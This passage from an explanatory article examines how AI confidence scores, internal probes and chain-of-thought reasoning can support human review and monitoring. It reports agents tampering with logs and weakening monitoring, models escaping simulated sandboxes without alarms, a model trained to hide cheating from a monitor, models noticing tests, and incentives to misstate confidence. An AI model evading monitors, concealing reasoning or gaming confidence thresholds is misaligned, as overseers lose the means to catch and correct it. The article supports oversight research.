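The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 0.75. With this information and extra reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices rose from 62.0% to 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini's from 64.7% to 87.1%. But the prompt already contained the accuracy, so the models only had to compare it with 0.75, which ordinary code would do correctly every time. A developer would do better to get the confidence from the model and have a program apply the threshold.

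A raw probability can be too weak a signal even when a program applies the threshold. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict whether a model's content-moderation decision was right. The classifier used token probabilities, stated confidence, and labels the model could use to report missing evidence or an unclear policy. They tested it on about 900 text decisions by gpt-4o-mini, 150 of which were wrong. The number of errors caught, given below, is calculated from the accuracy scores in the paper.

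| Basis for choosing cases to review | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Reported cost | Cost with each saving counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | 117 | $132 | $207 |
| Trained classifier | 148 | 105 | $38 | $118 |

The reported costs make review look better than it is, because the paper's formula subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches twice. The last column subtracts it only once and keeps the paper's assumption that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. Under that assumption, review lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. With the classifier, 71% were wrong, compared with 35% with the raw probabilities. The classifier was much better at choosing cases to review, but it saved little compared with no review.

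The result depends heavily on the costs. With a $50 loss and a $2 review, the same classifier selection would cost $2,546 and the same raw-probability selection $2,312, while reviewing all 900 decisions would cost $1,800. The classifier's advantage also varied between tasks. On a set of videos, it was no cheaper than the best raw-probability rule for three of nine models, even by the paper's own formula.

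A company may not need calibrated probabilities if its costs for reviews and errors are fixed. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) compares recalibrating a model's scores with choosing a threshold directly from the same labelled answers. On mathematical word problems, with a review costing 20% as much as an error, using a Qwen model's recalibrated scores meant that 76.9% of answers were accepted, and 5.1% of those were wrong. The direct threshold had almost the same total cost, and it did slightly better when a review cost 10% as much as an error. Recalibration had no consistent advantage across the experiments.

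Calibration is more useful when the stakes vary from case to case. If a review costs $2, the threshold should be 0.96 for an error that costs $50 and 0.9996 for one that costs $5,000. A calibrated score lets a company apply both thresholds without collecting new labels for each. However, to be 95% sure that an error rate was below 0.0004, the company would need about 7,500 labelled decisions with no errors. Reviewing every case is more sensible when errors are very costly.

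Monitors can also estimate confidence without asking the model for it. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system for classifying changes in patients' treatment. The system bases its confidence in a decision on how clinicians have ruled on similar changes, and it sends them the patients whose classifications have the least support for review. The estimates become more precise as clinicians review more patients. The method works with models that return only text, but it needs cases that resemble one another.

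### Outputs too rare to sample

An auditor may want to know what a model could do as well as what it has done. If an output has probability q, the chance that it is missing from n independent samples is

$$P(\text{not seen}) = (1-q)^n$$

An output with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 100 samples about 90% of the time. An auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or roughly 3/q samples for an output with a small probability q. Yet a service that handled a million such requests a day would produce the output about 1,000 times.

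An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate the probability of an output directly. The auditor gives the model the prompt followed by the exact text of the output, reads the probability of each output token and multiplies them. This takes only one pass through the network, which computes the probabilities at every position in a supplied text. Estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling repeatedly and counting how often the output appears would take about 100,000 samples for a standard error of 10% of its value.

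The auditor has to know which text to score. This is easy for an action with a fixed form, such as a particular command to delete a database. It's much harder for dangerous advice, which a model could word in thousands of ways. The probability of any one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the advice.

The single pass also works only if the model doesn't reason at length before acting. If it does, the auditor has to sample many chains of thought. Computing the action's probability after each chain can still reduce the number of samples needed if the model is often undecided at that point, but it helps little if one chain in a thousand leads to the action and the rest rule it out.

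Decoding settings also affect the probability of an output. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the smaller probability to about one in a million. An auditor therefore needs to use the same settings as the product. A list of the 20 most likely tokens may not include the one the auditor is checking for, which is one reason to give auditors fuller access than customers get.

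Ordinary calibration tests help little with rare outputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that frontier models sometimes take actions to which they had assigned very low probabilities, and note that standard calibration metrics miss these actions. The metrics usually score a model's main answer to each question, so an action the model takes once in a thousand runs hardly affects the result.

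If a company's logs include the probabilities, it can search them afterwards for low-probability actions. An action with a probability of 0.001 was unusual for that model in that context, and a person could check why the agent took it. The search would miss a coding agent that deleted tests if that action had a probability of 0.99.

### How sure is the monitor?

To detect misconduct, a company needs a monitor that judges the behaviour itself. The share of the monitor's alarms that are false depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.5% of its alarms are correct. At $2 per review, the company pays about $44 for each case it catches, which is little for a stolen password but a lot for a rude email.

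The monitor's confidence has the same problem. Let π be the share of misconduct in the data used for calibration and π′ the share in real use. If misconduct and harmless behaviour otherwise look the same in both settings, a confidence of p should become p′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a developer calibrated the monitor on a test set in which half the transcripts contained misconduct. If only one transcript in a thousand contains misconduct in real use, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a 0.9% chance of misconduct. The order of the scores doesn't change, so reviewers can still start with the highest-scoring transcripts, but they would greatly overestimate the chance of misconduct if they took the scores literally.

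An auditor may care less about individual transcripts than about the overall rate of misconduct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of labelled examples to correct for a judge's errors. The relationship is

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true rate}$$

where TPR is the share of bad cases the judge flags and FPR is the share of good cases it flags. In the example, the flag rate is 0.02 + 0.93 × 0.001, or 2.093%, and the auditor can solve for the true rate of 0.1%. But if the monitor really flags 2.1% of harmless transcripts and the auditor assumes 2.0%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 20,000 harmless transcripts. For rare misconduct, an auditor might learn more by reading the flagged cases.

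Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. If a judge's confidence indicates when it might be wrong, it can decide the easy cases and refer the rest to another judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested this with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev's confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra decided instead. Of 1,610 pairs of answers, Jev referred 31% to GPT-6 Astra. The combined system chose the better answer 0.9 percentage points more often than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the price.

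A second test used harder questions, on which Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The system passed 74% of these pairs to GPT-6, matched GPT-6's accuracy and still saved a quarter of the fee. This is good evidence that Jev's confidence is lower where its judgement is weak. When comparing answers, Jev gave a confidence of 0.9 or more in 12–21% of its errors, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6. GPT-6 had to write its probabilities as text, so part of the difference may come from how the probabilities were obtained rather than from the judge.

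Jev's confidence was worse at detecting its own errors when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when both answers had the same style. When judges had to assess prose without a reference text, every language model tested was confident but close to chance, and no confidence threshold could make those verdicts reliable.

Setting a threshold also takes care. Choosing the one that looked best on about 100 labelled cases carried a 45% risk of making the system more than two points less accurate than GPT-6. Li and colleagues reduced the risk to about 5% by also requiring a cautious lower estimate of accuracy to pass.

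*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a confidence threshold below which the judge abstains. This guarantees, with high probability, that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays under a chosen limit. Stricter limits require more labels. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 labelled cases, even if the judge makes no errors on them.

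The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines what happens when a developer fits a correction to a judge's confidence on one task and applies it to another. It treats failure on the new task as a separate problem from cheating, since the correction can fail even if no one is trying to fool the judge.

Adding more judges may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one decision model made 84 confident errors, and the median verdict of three language-model judges repeated 73 of them. Judges can agree because they share a mistake, as can samples from one model.

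### Signals from inside the network

Token probabilities come from the network's last step. In earlier steps, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which contain information that may not affect the visible answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and estimates the probability of some behaviour, such as deception. These estimates need the same correction for base rates as any other monitor's.

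In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared probes with monitors that read text. They gave small language models questions with a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020". The monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model would have answered otherwise. This test is useful because a correct answer that matches the hint doesn't prove that the model relied on the hint.

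A probe on the activations of the answer tokens was the most consistent monitor, and it worked both for models that reasoned in words and for models that reasoned only in activations. Monitors that read the reasoning could match the probe in mathematics, where the written steps sometimes contradicted the answer. The monitors kept most of their accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics problems but got worse on unfamiliar everyday questions. The researchers had trained models with only about a billion parameters to follow hints, so the probe might do less well on a large model that learned to follow hints without such training.

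Probes also need labelled examples of the behaviour, which are scarce for serious misconduct. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text, without training. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other tools turn activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction but doesn't require them to be true, so for a text about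 a dynasty, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

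The tool also found signs that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems on a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Because the figure for real conversations is so low, false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 26%, unless the tool makes many more errors on benchmark problems. The tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

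Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into monitoring with internal signals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had moved towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. One reason is a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening.

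### When confidence becomes a target

A confidence score can become less honest once something depends on it. Under the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used, a model does best when the confidence q that it states equals its true chance p of being right. Now suppose the developer adds a bonus b for finishing a task without human review, and review applies below 0.96:

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2 + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[q \ge 0.96]$$

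If an answer has a 0.85 chance of being correct, stating 0.96 lowers the model's expected score by only 0.11², or 0.0121. Any bonus larger than that makes overstating worthwhile. For an answer with a 0.50 chance, the same claim would lower the expected score by 0.21, so a small bonus would mainly inflate the figures just below the threshold. Training reinforces the numbers that bring more reward, so this can happen without the model planning any deception.

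The opposite incentive is just as easy to create. A model that loses reward for errors but not for cases it passes to a person may gain by appearing unsure. Under the same reward, stating 0.95 for an answer with a 0.99 chance of being right lowers the expected score by only 0.0016, and is enough to get the case passed on.

Training can also teach a model to produce a confidence figure when it has no basis for one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure in the prompt, calculate the expected cost and then decide whether to escalate. It made the right choice almost every time, even on a dataset it had not seen in training. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up and its share of right choices fell to about 84%, though its written calculation would look just as careful.

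Token probabilities and activations are harder to distort by accident, since most training doesn't reward particular values for them. This protection weakens if a developer trains on them. A model rewarded for its probe readings may learn to change what the probe measures while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. A developer who wants to rely on a signal for monitoring has good reason to keep it out of the training reward, or at least to keep a second signal out as a check.

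Random reviews are a simpler way to check any confidence score. A company could review 100 randomly chosen decisions that its model marked 0.97. It should find about 3 errors if the score is accurate and about 15 if the model is right only 85% of the time. The reviews would cost $200, and if fixing the overconfidence saved $5.50 per skipped case, the company would recover that cost after 37 such cases. But 100 reviews would have less than a 10% chance of including a harmful action that the model takes once in a thousand runs.

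## Does chain-of-thought reasoning give comparable transparency?

A chain of thought may not show how sure a reasoning model was of its answer, even if it runs to thousands of words and reads like an account of how the model reached its conclusion. The reader sees only one chain, and much of the model's uncertainty may be about which chain it writes.

### One transcript out of many

As the example of Kennedy and Nixon showed, the probability of an answer after reasoning is a sum over all the chains of thought the model might have written. If the tokens of a 5,000-token chain have a geometric mean probability of 0.95, the chain as a whole has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹, so a model will practically never write the same chain twice. An auditor can only sample n chains, r₁ to rₙ, and average the probabilities they give to an answer a to the question x:

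$$\hat{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a \mid x, r_i)$$

Suppose six of ten chains of thought end in Kennedy and four in Nixon. In each chain, the final-token probability of the answer it reaches is 0.99, but the average probability of Kennedy across all ten chains is 0.598.

The entropy of the answer is the sum of the uncertainty that the choice of chain resolves (the mutual information, I) and the uncertainty that remains once the chain is complete.

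$$H(a \mid x) = I(a; r \mid x) + \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,H(a \mid x, r)$$

In the example, the total uncertainty is 0.674 nats. Of this, 0.618 nats (about 92%) is uncertainty about which chain the model will write. The probability of the final token reflects only the remaining 0.056 nats (about 8%).

Some of that doubt must be visible in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, because the chains that lead to A and to B have to diverge at some point. But even a reader with those probabilities would struggle to find that point among hundreds of places where the model was choosing between synonyms. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a study of mathematical reasoning, reports that single token probabilities can be very close to 1 and poorly calibrated, while patterns over the whole chain give a more reliable confidence. This is a reason to read the probabilities of the reasoning tokens,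 but few users of commercial models can do so.

### How sure a chain sounds

Chains of thought are full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe I should check", which look like signs of doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested whether such wording reflects the model's internal confidence. They used seven open-weight models and five question sets covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, very hard expert questions, legal reasoning and multi-step reasoning about stories. Most combinations of model, question set and prompt had 1,000 questions.

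A second model scored how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues compared this score with three estimates of the model's confidence in the step:

- The first uses token probabilities, and is high when the model strongly favoured a few tokens at each position.
- The second combines token probabilities with the network's activations and carries confidence forward, so that doubt in an early step lowers the figure for later ones.
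- The third restarts the model ten times from the same point and counts how many of the new continuations are consistent with the original step.

The faithfulness of a chain is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. Gani and colleagues average this over the range of confidence that the model uses. For the two models with the fullest results, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the estimate.

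Those scores overstate how closely tone follows confidence. A model whose confidence was spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 would score about 0.93 if it wrote every step with a decisiveness of 0.75, even though its tone never changed. Rank correlations are more informative. Across whole chains, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the restart estimate. The first figure may be high partly because hedged wording is less predictable than plain wording, so decisiveness and the token-based estimate both respond to style.

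Decisiveness was also a poor guide to accuracy. QwQ-32B sounded slightly more decisive on the graduate-level questions, where it was right 47% of the time, than on the legal ones, where it was right 82% of the time. The smaller model sounded about as decisive on the expert questions as on the legal ones, but it got only 6% of the expert questions right.

On the same chains, the smaller model was more confident than QwQ-32B by the token-based estimate (0.77 against 0.69) but less confident by the other two. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match. They don't discuss the fact that all three estimates take the earlier steps of the chain as given, so none of them measures how often the model reaches each final answer over complete chains. A model that committed to answer A in its first sentence could score as confident at nearly every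 later step, even if its final answers were split 60 to 40 over complete chains.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions trained on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. Each table cell gives the figure before and after that training. The confidence comes from the activation-based estimate.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness | Median length (tokens) |
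|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level questions | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition mathematics | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level questions | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 800 → 8,100 |

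After the training, both models expressed hesitation and corrected themselves much more, but their internal confidence hardly changed. They had apparently learned the style of a careful reasoner along with the method. However, they were trained to imitate another model's text, and reinforcement learning on checked answers might have a different effect.

Gani and colleagues tried to fix the problem with two prompts that ask for faithful expressions of confidence, one of which also tells the model that it has good access to its own confidence. That approach had worked on models without reasoning training. On the reasoning models, accuracy rose but average faithfulness barely changed on any of the three estimates.

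Other training did change faithfulness. On the expert questions, the token-based estimate of faithfulness was 0.55 for Qwen3-8B, which is also a reasoning model, and 0.79 for a model trained from the same base on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The second model's answers sounded more confident while its token-level confidence was lower, which brought the two closer together. Neither its size nor its accuracy would have predicted its higher faithfulness.

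### Why other studies found that reasoning helps

Several studies have found that reasoning makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models followed the true probabilities far more closely than ordinary chat models did. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon and others reported that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. Yoon's group attributed this to habits such as exploring alternatives and backtracking.

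These results are compatible with those of Gani and colleagues because they concern a different kind of calibration. Yoon and others checked whether the confidence figure a model states after its reasoning matches how often it is right. Gani and colleagues compared the tone of each reasoning step with the model's internal signals, whether or not the answer was right. A model can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second. After reasoning training, Llama sounded much less sure on graduate-level questions. If it got most of them wrong, which is likely for a model of its size, its new tone was closer to its actual accuracy, and faithfulness fell because its internal estimates stayed too high. Gani and colleagues don't report accuracy for this comparison, so this explanation is untested.

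More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration, even for stated confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer, especially on the questions they got wrong. Yoon and others, by contrast, compared results with and without reasoning.

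The sum over chains suggests why both can be true. A model states its confidence after the chain, so the figure depends on what the chain contains. If the model tried two approaches and got different answers, its context contains evidence for doubt, but if it wrote ten pages in support of one answer, almost everything in its context favours that answer.

Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a model looks for flaws in the first chain and gives a new confidence without changing the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A critical reader can therefore sometimes find reasons for doubt in a chain whose conclusion sounds certain. Human readers may find this harder, since longer explanations tend to raise their confidence in an answer whether or not it is correct.

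### What only the text can show

The main reason to read a chain of thought is to learn what a model relied on or intends, rather than how confident it is. In the damaged parcel example, the 0.64 probability of a refund would be the same whether the model had relied on the customer's photos or had assumed, without checking, that the order was still under warranty. If the assumption appears in the reasoning, a support agent can look up the order and correct it. A coding agent's high probability for deleting a failing test doesn't reveal its intent, but its reasoning may include the sentence "the quickest way to make this pass is to remove the test".

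Some of what appears in reasoning text has no counterpart in the probabilities. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning during a pre-release test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A tester who knows this will put less weight on the model's good behaviour in the test.

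A chain of thought can also be a wrong or incomplete account of what the model did. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but argue that an incomplete record can still be a valuable extra layer of safety. Its value depends on how often a monitor can find what it is meant to detect.

### Measuring monitorability

The most thorough attempt to measure this is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. They work in three ways:

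- **Intervention.** The testers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process.** Experts list the few possible routes to a solution, such as the theorems that would prove a result, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
- **Outcome.** The testers can check a property of the output directly, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

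The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true-positive rate) by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears (the true-negative rate), as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of the positive cases and clears 80% of the negative ones scores 0.72. Tossing a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0. The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so the monitor in the earlier example of rare misconduct would score 0.93 even though nearly all its alarms were false.

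OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability, which rose in their early stages. The weakest result was very low monitorability on a test of whether the reasoning revealed that a model was trying to please the user.

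Model size also mattered. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax." OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, gave the monitor more information. The reasoning behind the model's reply was more helpful than the reply itself. This suggests that models reveal more in their reasoning than in their answers to a user's direct questions.

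The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses these tests, drawing 30 answers to each version of an intervention question. It selects the questions using one set of answers and scores them using another, because a large apparent effect in one set is often partly due to chance.

### When a model needs to write

Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that a model sometimes has to write down the reasoning that matters. A network can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it produces a token, so a problem that needs more steps forces the model to write down intermediate results and read them back. On an easy question, the network may compute the answer before the chain begins, and the chain can then be a justification after the fact.

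If this is right, monitors should work best on complex plans, which are also the most dangerous. An earlier study by Emmons and others supported this argument, finding that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required a chain of thought. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument has a gap, because a model may need a chain of thought to reach its answer and still leave out a factor that influenced that answer.

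In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from 22 facts about a patient. Bürger and colleagues counted the chain as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 0.01 when it had to answer at once. They then removed one fact at a time, sampled at least 1,000 chains with and without it, and calculated the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

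$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

If a model gives the correct diagnosis in 40% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 30% when it doesn't, R is 0.25. This means at least a quarter of the correct answers in the first case depend on the patient's sex, and an adequate set of chains of thought would mention its influence at least that often.

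On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, not counting cases where they only restated the fact at the start. A second medical task showed similar failures, with the chains seldom giving the patient's age or sex as a reason.

Most of the influence of these facts worked through the writing of the chain, even though the chain didn't mention them. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead handled the facts separately, in the last step before its answer. They took chains written without the fact, found the point at which the model had settled on a diagnosis, and added the fact to the prompt while keeping the chain fixed. The diagnosis's probability moved by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine.

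Bürger and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, but the sum over chains suggests a possible one. A fact can change how often each chain occurs without appearing in any of them. For example, every chain may be a sensible argument from the laboratory values, while the patient's sex makes arguments for one diagnosis slightly more common. A reader could not detect this from a single transcript, but could detect it by comparing answers over many runs, or by comparing probabilities when the model answers without a chain.

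These influences were harmless, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score on the measure by listing every fact as influential. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when misconduct requires many consecutive steps of dedicated reasoning, such as planning an attack. Their results are more worrying for biases and motives, which can affect a model's behavior without any planning.

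### Models need the text less

The argument from necessity also weakens as models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to ifeng Tech's account of tests by the UK's AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take the student about six minutes or less. GPT-6 Astra could therefore probably work out a plan as complex as a six-minute problem without leaving a record, at least in domains where it performs as well as it does in mathematics.

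Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain part of the trend in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured monitorability indirectly, by what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain contains. Reasoning without a chain improved as base models' perplexity fell, and changes to the network's architecture sometimes helped too. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so it falls when a model predicts text better. The pretraining that rewards calibrated token probabilities thus also makes written reasoning less necessary.

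A model that can control its chain of thought could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. Earlier in 2026, this seemed unlikely to become a problem soon. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lower case. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of their chains, and often wrote in the chain that they were failing. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the compliance rate more than tenfold.

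By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. The two OpenAI results can both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards, but the first is no longer a good reason to expect further training to keep models easy to monitor. Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but note that both measures are imperfect.

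AISI takes a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), in which Taylor and colleagues write that some of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had introduced a report based on 25 expert interviews about how oversight might degrade.

According to ifeng Tech, the December report also tested whether models could leave particular content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The report doesn't measure how often models omit content without being told to. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn that they are being monitored.

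Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a significant fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The reasoning could therefore still expose some of the behaviour that monitors most need to catch, even in a model with a lower monitorability score.

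Falling back on monitoring actions alone looks risky. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

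### Training a model to be readable

Developers have mostly tried to protect monitorability by not training the chain of thought directly. OpenAI, for example, has committed to not training directly on the content of its frontier models' reasoning, because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to write something else. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can do more than this.

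Their method rewards the model when its chain is informative about its output. For chain rᵢ and an output a of |a| tokens, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\Bigl[\ln P(a \mid x, r_i) - \ln \hat{P}(a \mid x)\Bigr]$$

where the second term is the average over sampled chains from the start of this section. If the model would give the same answer whatever it had written, the reward is zero. In the example with ten chains, it is ln(0.99/0.598), or 0.50, for a chain that ends in A and 0.90 for one that ends in B. The average over all answers is the mutual information. Anwar and colleagues concentrate the training on the least informative chains. They also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given chain, so that the model can't easily raise its reward by inventing a private code.

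They first tried to restore the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost when it was trained to produce shorter chains of thought. On a set of hard science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as measured by a judge model, while preserving 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

A harder test used a small Qwen model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor.

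| Training | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms on honest code | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after learning to hide | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Informative chains, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Informative chains, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer training with the penalty, although the monitorability score in the last column is better without it. They are right when misconduct is rare. If one program in a thousand cheated, about 1% of the alarms would be correct with the penalty and 0.3% without it. Longer chains can't explain the improvement, since the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a model rewarded simply for writing more.

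The results show that monitorability can rise as well as fall, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The method also rewards chains for predicting the output, not for naming the reasons for it. A chain that reasons from laboratory values to a diagnosis predicts the diagnosis very well, so it would receive a high reward even if it didn't mention that the patient's sex was the deciding factor.

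### Visible, faithful and monitorable

Claims about the transparency of reasoning often combine three properties that need separate evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Reasoning is visible if someone can read it. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, which requires more than sounding as sure as the model is. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline on new cases.

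Visible reasoning may be a provider's summary of the raw chain of thought rather than the model's own words. The summary may leave out the hedges, abandoned approaches and corrections that a reader would most need to judge the model's confidence. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

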